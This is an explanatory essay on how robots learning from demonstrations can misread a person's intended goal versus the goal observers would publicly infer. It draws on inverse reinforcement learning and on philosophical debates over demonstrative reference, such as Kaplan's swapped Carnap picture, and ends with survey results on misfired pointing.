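# Intended and publicly inferred targets in learning from demonstrations

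## What can go wrong between a demonstration and what is learned from it?

Learning from demonstrations is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning by which a machine picks up a task from watching someone perform it. A demonstration, in the broad sense, is any act that someone offers, or that an observer uses, as evidence of what a person means or wants. A pointing finger qualifies, and so does an hour of cooking. The object or goal that an observer takes the act to indicate is its target. Engineers turn to demonstrations because the alternatives are often harder: Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, point out that people can sometimes show a task more easily, or more safely, than they can program it or express it as a score for the robot to maximise. But a person can mean one thing while her act leads competent onlookers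 to conclude that she means another. (Philosophers of language have their own version, in which a speaker points at the wrong picture.)

Suppose a cook wants sugar. She keeps sugar in the left jar and salt in the right, and out of habit she reaches for them without looking. Someone has swapped the jars without her knowing, so she takes salt from the left one. Two friends can see what the jars hold but don't know about the swap, so they conclude that she wants salt. A household robot that learns her recipes by watching records the same reach.

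Her intended target, what she is trying to get, is sugar. The achieved outcome, what her act brings about, is salt. The public target, what a competent, attentive observer would take her to want given the openly available information, is also salt. The outcome and the public target are easy to confuse here because they match, but small changes to the kitchen would make them differ.

| What happens in the kitchen | Intended target | Achieved outcome | Public target |
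|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the jars; the friends see the contents but know nothing of the swap | Sugar | Salt | Salt |
| Someone swaps the jars; the friends watch it happen while the cook is out of the room | Sugar | Salt | Sugar |
| Nobody swaps anything, but the sugar jar has a wrong label, "salt", and the friends see only labels | Sugar | Sugar | Salt |

The target the robot infers is separate from all three. It may be sugar, salt, or "the left jar", which nobody in the room had in mind.

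The kitchen in which the friends watch the swap has a close relative in the laboratory. Király, Oláh and Kovács (2023), in *Can 18-Month-Olds Revise Attributed Beliefs?*, had an experimenter put two unfamiliar objects into two boxes in front of an infant and leave the room, whereupon a colleague swapped the objects. The experimenter came back, pointed at one box, said that she had put a "sefo" there, and asked the child for the sefo. Of 16 infants who had simply waited in the room, 14 went for the box she had not pointed at. In another group the infants visited the room next door in the meantime and found her peering back through a one-way mirror, so that she could have seen the swap. She then pointed and asked in just the same way, and 13 of 15 chose the box she pointed at. (In a control group the infants found her reading a book with the mirror covered, and 15 of 17 chose the other box.)

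The infants interpreted the same gesture differently depending on what they knew about what she had seen. The groups are small, and Király and colleagues acknowledge that other laboratories have failed to replicate earlier findings of this kind in infants, so the result is weak evidence about what 18-month-olds can do. It still illustrates well why "openly available" belongs in the definition of a public target. Observers interpret an act using what they know of the person's situation, so two equally competent observers with different knowledge can interpret it differently.

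We can ask whether the robot can recover the public target, the salt that the friends would name, and whether it can still recover the intended one, the sugar. When nothing in the kitchen has been swapped, the two targets are the same, so the robot's success doesn't show which one it tracks, and only a demonstration that misfires can.

### Four sources of misreading

The swapped jars are one way for a demonstration to mislead a learner. There are at least three others, and they need different remedies.

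- The demonstration fits several goals. The jars are where they should be and she takes the left one, but the robot cannot tell whether she wanted sugar, the nearer jar or the jar with the blue lid.
- The demonstrator has a false belief. She reaches left for sugar, and the left jar holds salt.
- She executes the act badly. She knows exactly where the sugar is, but her sleeve catches on the shelf and her hand closes on the salt.
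- The learner misjudges whether she is teaching. She holds the jar up to the light so that the robot can see it, and the robot, taking this for ordinary cooking, learns to hold jars up to the light.

It matters which of these has happened because watching for longer helps with only some of them. If the cook took the wrong jar because her sleeve caught, she will still mostly take sugar over a hundred mornings. If she wrongly believes the left jar holds sugar, she will reach left as steadily as someone who wants salt, until she tastes the cake or someone corrects her. A hundred identical mornings also won't show whether she chooses a jar for its sugar, its nearness or its blue lid, but one morning with the jars rearranged, and the cook aware of it, may settle the question.

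A false belief is harder to tell from clumsiness than the list makes it look, since both end with salt in the bowl. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour. They find relatively little work on whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs. Some robotics research does include both in its tests. *MindHelper* (2026) sets a robot two kinds of task. In one, the robot must notice that a person has an outdated belief about where something is, and step in once the belief blocks what the person is doing. In the other, it must infer an unstated goal from cues such as searching for an object or failing repeatedly at an action. In the published example, a man cannot find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, and the robot fetches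 it from the refrigerator.

David is an easier case than the cook because his search visibly fails. The cook gets a jar, takes a spoonful and carries on, satisfied, and nothing in her behaviour shows that she has made a mistake.

Systems that do handle a silent mistake have usually watched the swap. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020) includes a helping task in which a person reaches for a box and the system must first decide whether he has a false belief about it. In one example he does, and the system concludes that a helper should hand him the other box. In a companion example he has seen everything, so the system attributes no false belief to him, and he is reaching for the box to throw it away. This is the right sort of inference, but it depends on a record of who saw what, which a robot switched on after the jars have moved does not have.

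A robot can also be wrong about whether a person is teaching it. A robot that mistakes a lesson for ordinary cooking will copy gestures the cook made only for its benefit, while one that mistakes ordinary cooking for a lesson will look for significance in accidents, such as which hand she used. The distinction matters in the setting described by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the human and the robot as partners in a game in which both score according to what the human wants, though the robot does not know what that is. The human therefore has a reason to act informatively as well as efficiently, and a robot that ignores this reason will misread her.

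### Reinforcement learning and its inverse

Methods that try to infer goals from behaviour borrow their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a machine improves by trial and error. A state describes how things stand at a given moment, such as where each jar is, what it holds and what is already in the bowl. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as reaching left or reaching right. Actions change the state, sometimes unpredictably, and a rule gives the chance of each possible next state. A reward function represents a goal by assigning numbers to states or actions. In Rawat and Rust's chess example, it assigns 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to a draw.

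A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each available action. The best policy collects the most reward on average over all future states, with later rewards usually discounted, or counted for somewhat less than earlier ones. The states, actions, transition rule, rewards and discount together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

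The cook's reward function favors sugar in the bowl and penalizes salt. Her policy is to reach left when the recipe calls for sugar. On most days this policy serves the reward function well, but this morning it does not, because she is wrong about the state. The robot can see her action and the jars, but not her reward function or her beliefs.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for a good policy. This works for chess, but it is less useful for training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, because nobody can readily say what the reward function should be, as Rawat and Rust note, following earlier work by Christiano and colleagues. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. Russell (1998) sketched the idea in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*,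 and Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They intended IRL both for finding out what reward a natural system such as an animal is optimising and for giving a machine a reward function from which it could learn skilled behaviour.

A machine can also copy the expert's actions without inferring the goal, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. It collects pairs of states and expert actions and fits a policy to them, much as an image classifier is trained on labelled pictures. This is simple and often works, but small errors take the machine into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to copy, so the errors compound. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A cloner learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has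 no guidance at a junction the expert never reached. An IRL learner might instead infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can apply that preference anywhere in the city.

A goal is also a compact thing to learn. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans*, call the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. One reward function in Ng and Russell's experiments rewards only a single state. There is also evidence that reward functions transfer. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a four-legged artificial ant lost the use of two legs after training. An ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, but one given a reward function from a version of IRL built to separate the goal from the surroundings could develop a new crawling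 gait. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of estimated drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Inferring a goal from behaviour can still go wrong. The first problem is the ambiguity at the top of the list above, which is worse than the blue lids example suggests. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits the cook's reach and anything else she might have done. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it with heuristics that prefer, among the reward functions that fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms worse policies by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward function but doesn't establish that the cook wanted sugar.

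The false belief is a deeper problem for IRL because the usual set-up doesn't allow for one. Ng and Russell define the task as finding a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior", but given the jars in front of her, the cook's behaviour is optimal for someone who wants salt, not sugar. The set-up assumes that people's beliefs about the effects of their actions match the real probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and they observe that IRL methods which learn directly from recorded transitions, with no explicit model of how the world works, still rely on it implicitly. In the Google Maps case, a driver who avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed would produce the same route data as a driver who dislikes bridges. Such cases may well average out over millions of trips, unless many drivers share the mistake.

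When researchers already know what people want, they can sometimes infer what those people believe from their choices. Anderson and colleagues, in work that Rawat and Rust summarise, studied where professional tennis players choose to serve. Because the server wants to win the game, odd choices of serve are evidence about what the players believe, given some further assumptions about the form that beliefs can take. Anderson and colleagues argue that distorted beliefs explain the players' suboptimal play. The robot could infer the cook's beliefs in the same way if it already knew that the cook wanted sugar, but then it would not need the demonstration.

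Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own unknown standard, even if it never recovers that standard. A robot that learns from a good driver therefore doesn't need the driver's true reward function to drive well. But the guarantee is little help to the cook, who did badly by her own standard this morning, because a robot that puts salt in the cake has matched her performance.

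Gammelli and colleagues say that IRL "captures the expert's intent rather than their exact actions". This fairly describes its advantage over cloning when the demonstrator's beliefs are true. But the cook's belief was false, and in her case copying can serve her intent better. Suppose someone returns the swapped jars to their usual places overnight. A robot that copied her actions will reach left and, by luck, get the sugar she wanted. A robot that inferred a taste for salt will reach for the right-hand jar, where the salt now is, and will look for salt in every other kitchen too.

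## If a speaker points at the wrong thing, which thing has she referred to?

The philosopher David Kaplan imagined pointing over his shoulder, without looking, at a place on his wall where a picture of the logician Rudolf Carnap had long hung, and saying, "That is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century." But in the scenario, someone has replaced the picture, without telling him, with one of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president.

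Kaplan means the picture of Carnap but points at the one of Agnew. Philosophers of language ask which picture his word "that" refers to. The dictionary meaning of a demonstrative, such as "this" or "that", doesn't single out an object. Something else about the occasion must do so, and philosophers say that it fixes the reference.

We can approach the question by asking whether Kaplan's sentence is true. It is true if "that" refers to Carnap's picture, wherever that picture is now. But the sentence sounds false to most philosophers who discuss the case, and *Parasitic intentions* (2023) adds that ordinary speakers in a survey tended to agree. Smit notes in *Game Theory and Demonstratives* that the natural reply is "No it isn't, that is Spiro Agnew", which treats the picture on the wall as the topic of conversation.

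Kaplan later changed his mind about what this case shows. In "Dthat" (1978), where he first described it, he concluded that a gesture can determine what a speaker refers to even when she intends to refer to something else, though he also thought that a gesture is not enough on its own. Reimer (1992), in *Three Views of Demonstrative Reference*, explains why with an example. Someone who points at Fido and says "That is Fido" is also pointing at Fido's coat, at a patch of the coat and perhaps at a flea. Her intention to talk about the dog settles which of these she refers to.

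By "Afterthoughts" (1989), Kaplan had come to think that reference is fixed entirely by what he called the directing intention, the speaker's intention to point at an object that she perceives and has focused on. He now considered the pointing a mere aid to communication, "like speaking more slowly and loudly". He moved the picture case to a footnote as "complex and atypical", and strictly speaking his new theory doesn't cover it, since he isn't looking at either picture. Reimer objects that such cases are the last ones a theorist may set aside, since the rival theories give different answers only when the intention and the pointing pick out different objects, as with the cook's jars.

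### Gestures and other public cues

The simplest rival to Kaplan's later view is that the gesture fixes the reference. On this view, Kaplan referred to Agnew's picture. Radulescu (2019), in *A Defence of Intentionalism about Demonstratives*, repeats an early example of Reimer's that supports it. Someone asks a woman which dog is Fido. She opens her arms to Fido and says "This is Fido", just as Fido bolts and another dog, Spot, jumps into her arms. She seems to have said something false about Spot.

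Pointing doesn't by itself single out one object. A finger aimed at the picture of Agnew is also aimed at the frame, the glass and the nail. People can also refer without any gesture, as when they say "This is such a humid day."

Howard Wettstein (1984) therefore also considers other publicly available cues. He holds that the referent is what a competent and attentive addressee would pick out from the cues the speaker appears to rely on, including her words. Because Kaplan says "is a picture", he is talking about the picture and not the nail. Wettstein sees language as a social institution in which anyone who says "that" takes on responsibility for making clear what she is talking about.

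Reimer's counterexample relies on the role Wettstein gives to words as cues. Fido and Spot are standing together, equally noticeable. A speaker mistakes Spot for Fido, nods vaguely towards the pair and tells Fido's owner, "That's your dog Fido." The best available cue is the phrase "your dog Fido", which picks out Fido. So on Wettstein's view she has said something true about Fido, but she seems to have said something false about Spot. Wettstein could stop counting that part of the sentence as a cue, but then it would be hard to explain how "that" refers to the tie in "That's a nice tie".

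Christopher Gauker (2008) also holds that something outside the speaker's mind determines what she refers to, and he argues that nothing inside it could. His target is intentionalism, the view that a speaker's intention fixes what her "this" or "that" refers to. If intentionalism were true, he argues, a hearer could not work out what the speaker is referring to. The hearer can observe the speaker's pointing finger, her words and the room, but not her intention, so it is hard to see how the hearer could use that intention to identify the referent. *Proximal intentions intentionalism* (Tamburini 2024) lists this among the standard objections to intentionalism.

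One reply distinguishes what makes an object the referent from how a hearer identifies it. Similarly, an infection can make a patient ill even though the doctor sees only his temperature chart. Tamburini, who credits the distinction to Kent Bach and to Stephen Neale and Stephen Schiffer, agrees that theorists often conflate the two. Another reply is that people are good at guessing what others have in mind. Smit treats communication as a coordination game, in which speaker and hearer each do best by anticipating the other. He cites experiments by Herbert Clark and colleagues (1983) in which judgments about what a demonstrative referred to varied with what the speaker and hearer could take for granted between them.

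These replies seem adequate for everyday cases, but less so when the cues mislead. Kaplan's visitor may reason faultlessly and still arrive at the wrong picture, and what she says next will depend on her conclusion rather than on his intention. An intentionalist can accept this, but only by giving up the idea that reference explains how hearers respond.

### One intention or several?

On Radulescu's version of intentionalism, a demonstrative refers to whatever the speaker is thinking of in the matching part of the thought she intends to express. The audience plays no part in determining the referent. Radulescu applies this to an example from Jeffrey King, who imagines sitting on a crowded beach, fixing his attention on a distant woman, waving vaguely to the south and saying "She is athletic." King finds it implausible that he has referred to her. Radulescu answers that King has referred to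 her but has failed to communicate.

Radulescu adds a case of his own. Julia, who is teaching a class on ontology, waves towards some chairs and says, "That is more than the sum of its atoms." She holds this view only about objects made of natural materials, so she means the one wooden chair among the plastic ones. Her students can't tell which chair she means. Graduate students who know her views could tell at once, though she would be speaking just as carelessly. Radulescu holds that her word "that" refers to the wooden chair whether or not her audience can work this out.

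Radulescu's verdict on Kaplan's pictures depends on what Kaplan had in mind. If Kaplan was expressing a thought from memory and pointed only to help his audience, "that" refers to Carnap's picture. If he had merged the remembered picture and the one he was pointing at into a single thought, he was confused, and Radulescu leans towards saying that "that" refers to nothing. Radulescu resists only the answer most people give, that it refers to Agnew's picture. He argues that our impressions respond to the failure of the speaker's whole plan to communicate and don't isolate the part that concerns reference. That may be right, but it leaves little evidence for any theory of reference, including his.

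Michael Devitt (2022) holds that a demonstrative refers to the particular object that the speaker is expressing a thought about. Her thought is typically about that object because she perceives it or remembers perceiving it. Devitt does not appeal to an intention to refer, which he considers psychologically implausible. On his view, if Kaplan's thought is about the picture he used to see, then he spoke truly about Carnap's picture. Tamburini rejects the view because of this result, although he allows that the verdict is unclear if Kaplan's thought confuses the two pictures.

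Many intentionalists would rather agree that Kaplan referred to Agnew's picture. They point out that he intends to refer to Carnap's picture, but also to the picture behind him, which is Agnew's. In Bach's version, the intention that matters is to get the audience to identify an object by thinking of it in a certain way, here as the thing Kaplan is pointing at.

Reimer, who by 1992 gave both gestures and intentions a role, describes where the extra intention comes from. Kaplan's primary intention is to talk about Carnap's picture, and he falsely believes that the picture in the direction of his finger is Carnap's. He therefore has a secondary intention to talk about the picture in that direction. Because this secondary intention is about a picture, it also rules out the frame and the nail.

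Tamburini thinks that the reply is ad hoc until someone explains why the secondary intention should be the one that counts, and he looks for the best explanation in the theory of action. People often do one thing by doing another. A student who volunteers by raising her hand intends to do both, and she intends to raise her hand because she intends to volunteer. In the same way, Kaplan tries to talk about Carnap's picture by talking about the picture behind him. The proposal is that the intention closest to the act, which Tamburini calls the proximal intention, fixes the reference.

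He argues that this doesn't work either. Kaplan points backwards because he believes that Carnap's picture is on the wall behind him, but the frame and the nail are there too. To single out a picture, we have to add another of his beliefs, and the answer depends on which one we choose. Suppose he believes that Carnap's picture is a painting, but the picture of Agnew that is actually there is a photograph. Kaplan would have accepted both "the painting behind me" and "the picture behind me" as descriptions of what he meant, but the first fits nothing on the wall and the second fits Agnew's picture.

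We also can't use just the word "picture" from his sentence to fix the reference, because the sentence continues "of one of the greatest philosophers", which rules out Agnew's picture. And if the description after "is" always helped to fix the reference, nobody could say anything false with a sentence of the form "That is an F".

*Parasitic intentions* makes a more general objection. An intention doesn't determine what the speaker refers to just because it involves a description. Jeff Speaks imagines someone choosing among numbered plastic balls, one of which contains $100. The chooser points at ball 58 and says "that ball", intending to refer to whichever ball has the money. The money is in ball 113, yet "that ball" clearly refers to ball 58. Bach, King and others require, in one form or another, that hearers be able to recognise the object from the intention that determines reference. But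 hearers recognise the object from the pointing and the words, and once a theorist has appealed to those, it is no longer obvious what the intention adds.

King's own theory builds the hearer in openly. A demonstrative refers to an object only if the speaker intends it to and a competent, attentive, reasonable hearer would recognise that she does. According to Radulescu, King concludes that in Kaplan's case reference simply fails, and *Parasitic intentions* likewise has him saying that the sentence is neither true nor false. (Tamburini, however, groups King with the theorists who aim for Agnew's picture.)

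Radulescu asks why the theory should appeal to a reasonable hearer. If the theory is about what a speaker must do to communicate successfully, it should concern her actual hearer, however inattentive. But if a speaker referred to an object only when her actual hearer identified it correctly, no hearer could ever misunderstand which object she had referred to.

### The careless professor

The claim that Kaplan has several intentions seems less helpful after a small change that Kepa Korta and John Perry make to his story in *Critical Pragmatics* (2011). Witek (2022) examines their version closely in *Intention and Responsibility in Demonstrative Reference*. A professor knows that two portraits hang on the wall behind him, one of Carnap, nearer the podium, and one of Dick Cheney. He means to point at the portrait of Carnap and say that it is a painting of the greatest philosopher of the twentieth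 century. He says this but points badly, and a line from his shoulder through his forefinger ends at Cheney's portrait.

Kaplan, like the cook whose jars someone had swapped, didn't know that the picture behind him had changed. The professor knows where each picture hangs and points at the wrong one by accident, like the cook whose sleeve caught on the shelf. In his case "the picture behind me" fails to identify a picture, because there are two. "The picture I am pointing at" picks out Cheney's, which is the result Witek derives from Bach's theory. "The picture I can draw attention to by pointing" picks out Carnap's, and Korta and Perry describe the professor's intention this way. For them, a speaker's directing intention concerns the object that prompted her remark, under some role it plays for her, such as being something she can see or point out. They still agree with Bach that Kaplan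 referred to Agnew's picture.

Both descriptions seem to fit what the professor intends, so we can't tell which portrait he referred to just by noting that he has several intentions.

An example from Reimer divides the theories in the same way. A woman has left her keys on a colleague's desk, next to the colleague's keys. Looking at her own keys, she reaches out, picks up the colleague's by mistake and says "These are mine." Applied strictly, the theories give the following referents.

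| What fixes the reference | Kaplan's pictures | The professor's portraits | The keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cues (Wettstein) | Agnew's | Cheney's | The colleague's |
| The particular object that the speaker has in mind | Carnap's | Carnap's | Her own |
| The intention that hearers think of the thing pointed at (Bach) | Agnew's | Cheney's | The colleague's |
| The intention to refer to what one can draw attention to by pointing (Korta and Perry) | Agnew's | Carnap's | Her own |
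| The speaker's intention, if a reasonable hearer would recognise it (King) | None | None | None |

### What the speaker answers for

According to Korta and Perry, a student who leaves the hall believing that Cheney was a great philosopher has reached that belief "by a perfectly legitimate process", and the professor is responsible. They call this the forensic element in our ordinary talk of what someone said, but they regard it as a side effect of his utterance, with no bearing on which portrait he referred to.

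Witek thinks it does have a bearing. His argument uses J. L. Austin's distinction between three things a person does in speaking. Suppose Ann says "Peter is a friend." She performs a locutionary act by representing Peter as a friend. She also performs an illocutionary act by vouching for it, so that her hearers may repeat it on her authority and she can't properly deny it later. The effects of an illocutionary act are changes in what people are entitled or committed to. Finally, she may surprise her hearers or calm them down. These are perlocutionary effects, which simply happen to people as a result of what she says. Korta and Perry count the consequences of careless pointing as perlocutionary.

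Their own courtroom version of the story makes that hard to accept. In it, the professor is an eyewitness. Two defendants sit at a table, and he means to identify the man in the middle, but he points at the man beside him and says, "I saw that man do it." The jurors come away with a belief about the co-defendant, and they are also entitled to say that the witness testified against him. This is an illocutionary effect, which can't be described without saying whom the testimony was about. Witek concludes that the utterance has a content about the co-defendant, whatever the witness meant.

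One advantage of the courtroom example over the lecture hall is that the jurors have no sign of a mistake, whereas a student who recognises Cheney may suspect that the professor has pointed at the wrong thing.

Witek proposes that an utterance has two contents. Its intended content depends on the speaker's directing intention, much as Korta and Perry say. Its public content depends on how competent hearers would interpret her words and gestures, and she has to answer for this content. The two are usually the same. When they differ, the participants may have to negotiate which one to use in the conversation, and in formal settings such as lectures and trials the hearers' understanding is decisive.

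Witek takes his idea of responsibility from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. For Hart, to say that a person did something is to hold that person responsible for an outcome, and certain facts can defeat the claim. If John's arm knocks a glass off the table, we say that John broke the glass, but we take it back if we learn that a spasm moved his arm. Witek treats pointing the same way. When the line of Ann's finger reaches an object, her hearers may take her to have demonstrated it, unless she had a spasm. Carelessness does not defeat the claim. The witness was in control of his arm and should have looked where he was pointing.

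Conversations are also evidence for a public content. When the woman picks up the wrong keys and says "These are mine", her colleague can answer, "No, you are wrong. Those are not your keys; they are mine." This makes sense as a correction only if "these" and "those" concern the same keys, the ones in the woman's hand. If her utterance had only its intended content, she would have said something true about her own keys, and the colleague would have misunderstood her. Reimer observes that she could then properly reply, "Yes, these are your keys, but I never said they were mine", but it is hard to imagine the colleague accepting this.

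In Witek's example of a case that needs both contents at once, two people are watching Laurel and Hardy. The first says, "Laurel fell. He pushed him." He means that Hardy pushed Laurel, but he mixes up his gestures, pointing at Laurel as he says "he" and at Hardy as he says "him". The second person notices the mistake and replies, "That explains why Laurel fell. But it is *he* who pushed *him*", stressing the pronouns and pointing first at Hardy and then at Laurel.

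No single content makes sense of both halves of this reply. In the first half, "that" must refer to what the speaker intended to say, since Laurel's fall would be explained if Hardy pushed him, but not if he pushed Hardy. The second half corrects the claim that Laurel pushed Hardy, which is what the speaker's words and gestures together expressed.

The example does seem to require two contents, but it fits awkwardly with the definition of the public one, which was supposed to follow how competent hearers would interpret the speaker. This hearer is competent and knows exactly what he meant, so the public target here is the same as the intended one. She corrects the achieved outcome, the claim that his pointing in fact produced. The witness and the woman with the keys are clearer cases of a public target that differs from the intended one, because their hearers have no reason to suspect a slip.

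### Objections to the two contents

Witek considers the objection that he has only renamed an older distinction. Saul Kripke (1977) distinguished what a speaker refers to from what her words refer to by virtue of their meaning. Witek replies that the meaning of "that" is not enough to determine a referent, so the word has no referent of Kripke's second kind. In his account, public content belongs to the speaker's act, and hearers attribute it by shared standards for deciding what people have done, which go well beyond the meanings of words.

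An example of Smit's supports the idea that public reference is separate from both whom the speaker means and whom the name refers to. A confused undergraduate wants to talk about Thomas Kuhn, who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He thinks the book's author is called Popper, and has heard that this author was an anarchist who taught at Berkeley, a description that actually fits Paul Feyerabend. When he remarks on Popper's anarchism and Berkeley, he means Kuhn and the name refers to Popper, but everyone listening will take him to be talking about Feyerabend.

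Smit argues that demonstratives never have a referent by virtue of meaning, and that this removes the puzzle about Kaplan. On his view, the speaker refers to Carnap's picture, Agnew's picture is the public referent, and people who insist that the word "that" itself refers to Agnew's picture have mistaken public reference for a fact about the word. He and Witek disagree about which notion comes first. In an earlier paper, Smit defined the public referent as the object that best fits the public evidence about what the speaker is referring to, so the public notion presupposes the private one. Witek puts the public notion first. He thinks we first learn to say what people have done, and get the idea of an intention from that.

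The other objection is that Witek agrees with Korta and Perry on all the facts, and that they only apply the word "reference" to different ones. Witek answers that we can't say what a speaker has committed herself to without giving the content of the commitment, so content and responsibility can't be separated as Korta and Perry suppose. A reviewer of his paper tried to separate them with an example set at a party. Ann wants to introduce her friend Paul to Mark. She doesn't notice that Paul has gone to fetch his drink, and she points at a stranger called John while saying, "Mark, please meet my friend Paul." She is responsible for giving Mark a reason to think that John is her friend Paul, but that doesn't affect whom the name "Paul" refers to.

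Witek accepts this about the name and maintains that Ann's gesture still gives her introduction a public content about John. This reply is consistent, but in making it Witek concedes that a speaker can be responsible for a misunderstanding that doesn't change what her words refer to. Korta and Perry could say the same about "that man". The dispute seems to be partly about how to use the word "reference". On either description, though, the jurors are entitled to say that the witness accused the co-defendant.

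### Reference without control

If speakers are responsible for careless gestures, they may also be responsible for gestures they can't control. Una Stojnić, Matthew Stone and Ernie Lepore (2013) describe a speaker who wants to refer to Ann, but her arm gets stuck and she accidentally points at Sue while saying "She is happy." They maintain that the speaker has referred to Sue, since her audience can object that Sue isn't happy, and the speaker can't acceptably deny having said that Sue was.

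In *Intentionalism out of control*, Pavese and Radulescu doubt that she has referred to anyone. She performed no act of pointing, they argue, because her arm getting stuck merely happened to her. If reference didn't require an act, they add, ants that happened to form the word "this" could refer to something, with the help of a flock of birds in the shape of an arrow. In an earlier paper, Radulescu also questions the evidence from the audience's objections. If everyone present knows that she meant Ann, they can ask why she pointed at Sue, but they would be wrong to report that she said Sue is happy.

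Witek could say much the same about the stuck arm, given his treatment of spasms. But in one of his examples, an accident does acquire a public content. A queen and her ministers are discussing where to build a palace. Just as the prime minister asks where it should go, the queen's finger accidentally hits the map. The ministers take this as her decision, and she doesn't correct them. Witek holds her responsible for the result, although she intended nothing by the movement. Presumably her silence matters, since she could have spoken up.

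Pavese and Radulescu think lack of control raises a different problem for intentionalists, who have tended to assume that if a speaker's intention fixes the reference, she must control what she refers to. Mariya, who has just begun to learn English, wants to complain to the building's administrator about a neighbour, Davis, who is standing nearby. She can't remember whether the English word she needs is "dada", "that" or "dodo", so she picks "that" at random and gets it right. She seems to have referred to Davis, but only by luck, like a novice who pots a difficult ball at snooker.

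In another example, a tired father named Hans is telling his child a story in English. His words keep coming out mangled, and he has given up hope of making sense when he produces "that is my bike!" He too seems to have referred to something, without control and without expecting to succeed. Pavese and Radulescu say that he would have referred to nothing if the same sentence had come out while he was making noises just to amuse the child, with no story in mind. They conclude that reference doesn't require control, but does require the speaker to aim to talk about a thing, though this aim may fall short of a full intention.

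This rests on the judgment that Mariya and Hans do refer, which not everyone will share. If it is correct, a speaker who succeeds by luck can still have an intended target, just as the witness can still have a public target even though his mistake was careless.

### Two targets for a learner

A machine that learns from demonstrations can infer both the intended target and the public target, even if philosophers disagree about which one is the referent. Radulescu, who argues that intentions alone determine reference, remarks that the parties to the debate can agree on what everyone was thinking and still disagree on the semantics. Smit makes a similar point about the hearer in Kaplan's example. Once she knows both that the speaker had Carnap's picture in mind and that he meant to talk about the picture on the wall, nothing else she could learn about the case would affect what she does.

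The intended and publicly inferred targets each need careful definition. Tamburini reports arguments by Speaks, and by Eliot Michaelson and Ethan Nowak, that no single description of an ideal hearer gives the right referent in every case. This is a problem for a theory of reference, but an engineer can avoid it by stipulating what the observer knows.

The intended target can be indefinite too. Radulescu borrows an example from Susanna Siegel in which a salesman reaches into a display case and puts his hand on a blue silk tie. Through the glass top he sees a colleague's hand on a red tie, mistakes that hand for his own and tells a customer, "This one is red." He believes he is seeing and feeling the same tie. If the customer wants something red, the tie he sees is the better candidate for what he means, and if she wants silk of any colour, the tie he feels is. If she has asked for a red silk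 tie, there may be no fact about which tie he means, in which case there would be nothing for a learner to recover.

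## How do people read demonstrations that misfire?

Philosophers who disagree about Kaplan's pictures often appeal to how his sentence sounds to them, which varies among them. Rostworowski, Kuś and Maćkiewicz (2022) presented similar cases to ordinary English speakers. In one story, Olivia and James are watching two dogs at a show, a red Irish Setter and a chocolate Labrador. Olivia wants to point to the Labrador, but the dogs are running so fast that she accidentally points to the Setter as she says, "This dog is chocolate." The researchers asked whether her statement was true.

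The statement is true if Olivia's intention determines which dog she referred to, because the Labrador is chocolate, and false if her gesture does. But people who answer "false" aren't necessarily going by the gesture. They may agree with King, on whose theory Olivia has referred to nothing because a reasonable hearer couldn't recognise her intention. The researchers therefore wrote another version, in which Olivia wrongly thinks that the Labrador is red. She again tries to point to the Labrador but points to the Setter instead, and says, "This dog is red." Only someone who goes by the gesture should call this true.

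| What fixes the reference | "This dog is chocolate" | "This dog is red" |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's intention | True | False |
| The gesture | False | True |
| The speaker's intention, if a reasonable hearer would recognise it | Neither, or false | Neither, or false |

The researchers also tested two other ways an object might be mistaken for the intended one. In the description stories, the speaker uses the wrong noun. Olivia confuses the breeds and says "This Setter is chocolate" when she means the Labrador. In the salience stories, the other object is more prominent. Olivia and James have moved on from the Labrador's crate, and James is petting a playful Setter when Olivia, still thinking about the Labrador, says, "This dog is chocolate." Parallel stories involved wedding cakes and chess pieces.

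The researchers recruited 371 people online and kept 290 after excluding non-native speakers and anyone who failed a comprehension or attention check. Each participant read one story of each kind. The percentages below exclude the roughly 10 per cent of answers that were "cannot say".

| What picks out the other object | Speaker's claim fits only the intended object | Speaker's claim fits only the other object |
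|---|---|---|
| Gesture | 78.2% said "false" | 63.8% said "true" |
| Description | 95.2% said "false" | 56% said "true" |
| Salience | 67.9% said "true" | 61.2% said "false" |

When the gesture missed, most people went by the gesture in both versions, which neither pure intentionalism nor King's theory predicts. The description results are harder to interpret. The 56 per cent is not reliably more than half. The 95.2 per cent may be so high because people who took "This Setter is chocolate" to mean that the dog is a Setter and is chocolate would call it false even if they thought it was about the Labrador. They would also call "This Setter is red" false if they thought it was about the Labrador, which could account for some of the "false" answers to that sentence. Rostworowski and colleagues suggest instead that these stories were harder to follow because the speaker makes two mistakes at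 once.

In the salience stories, most people based their answers on the intention, but in short follow-up experiments with the dog story, the answers changed with the order of the questions, the wording of the question about truth and the way the story explained Olivia's error. The researchers think that prominence and intention both influence people's answers, and that the competing object in these stories may not have been prominent enough to outweigh the intention.

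### Did participants notice a secondary intention?

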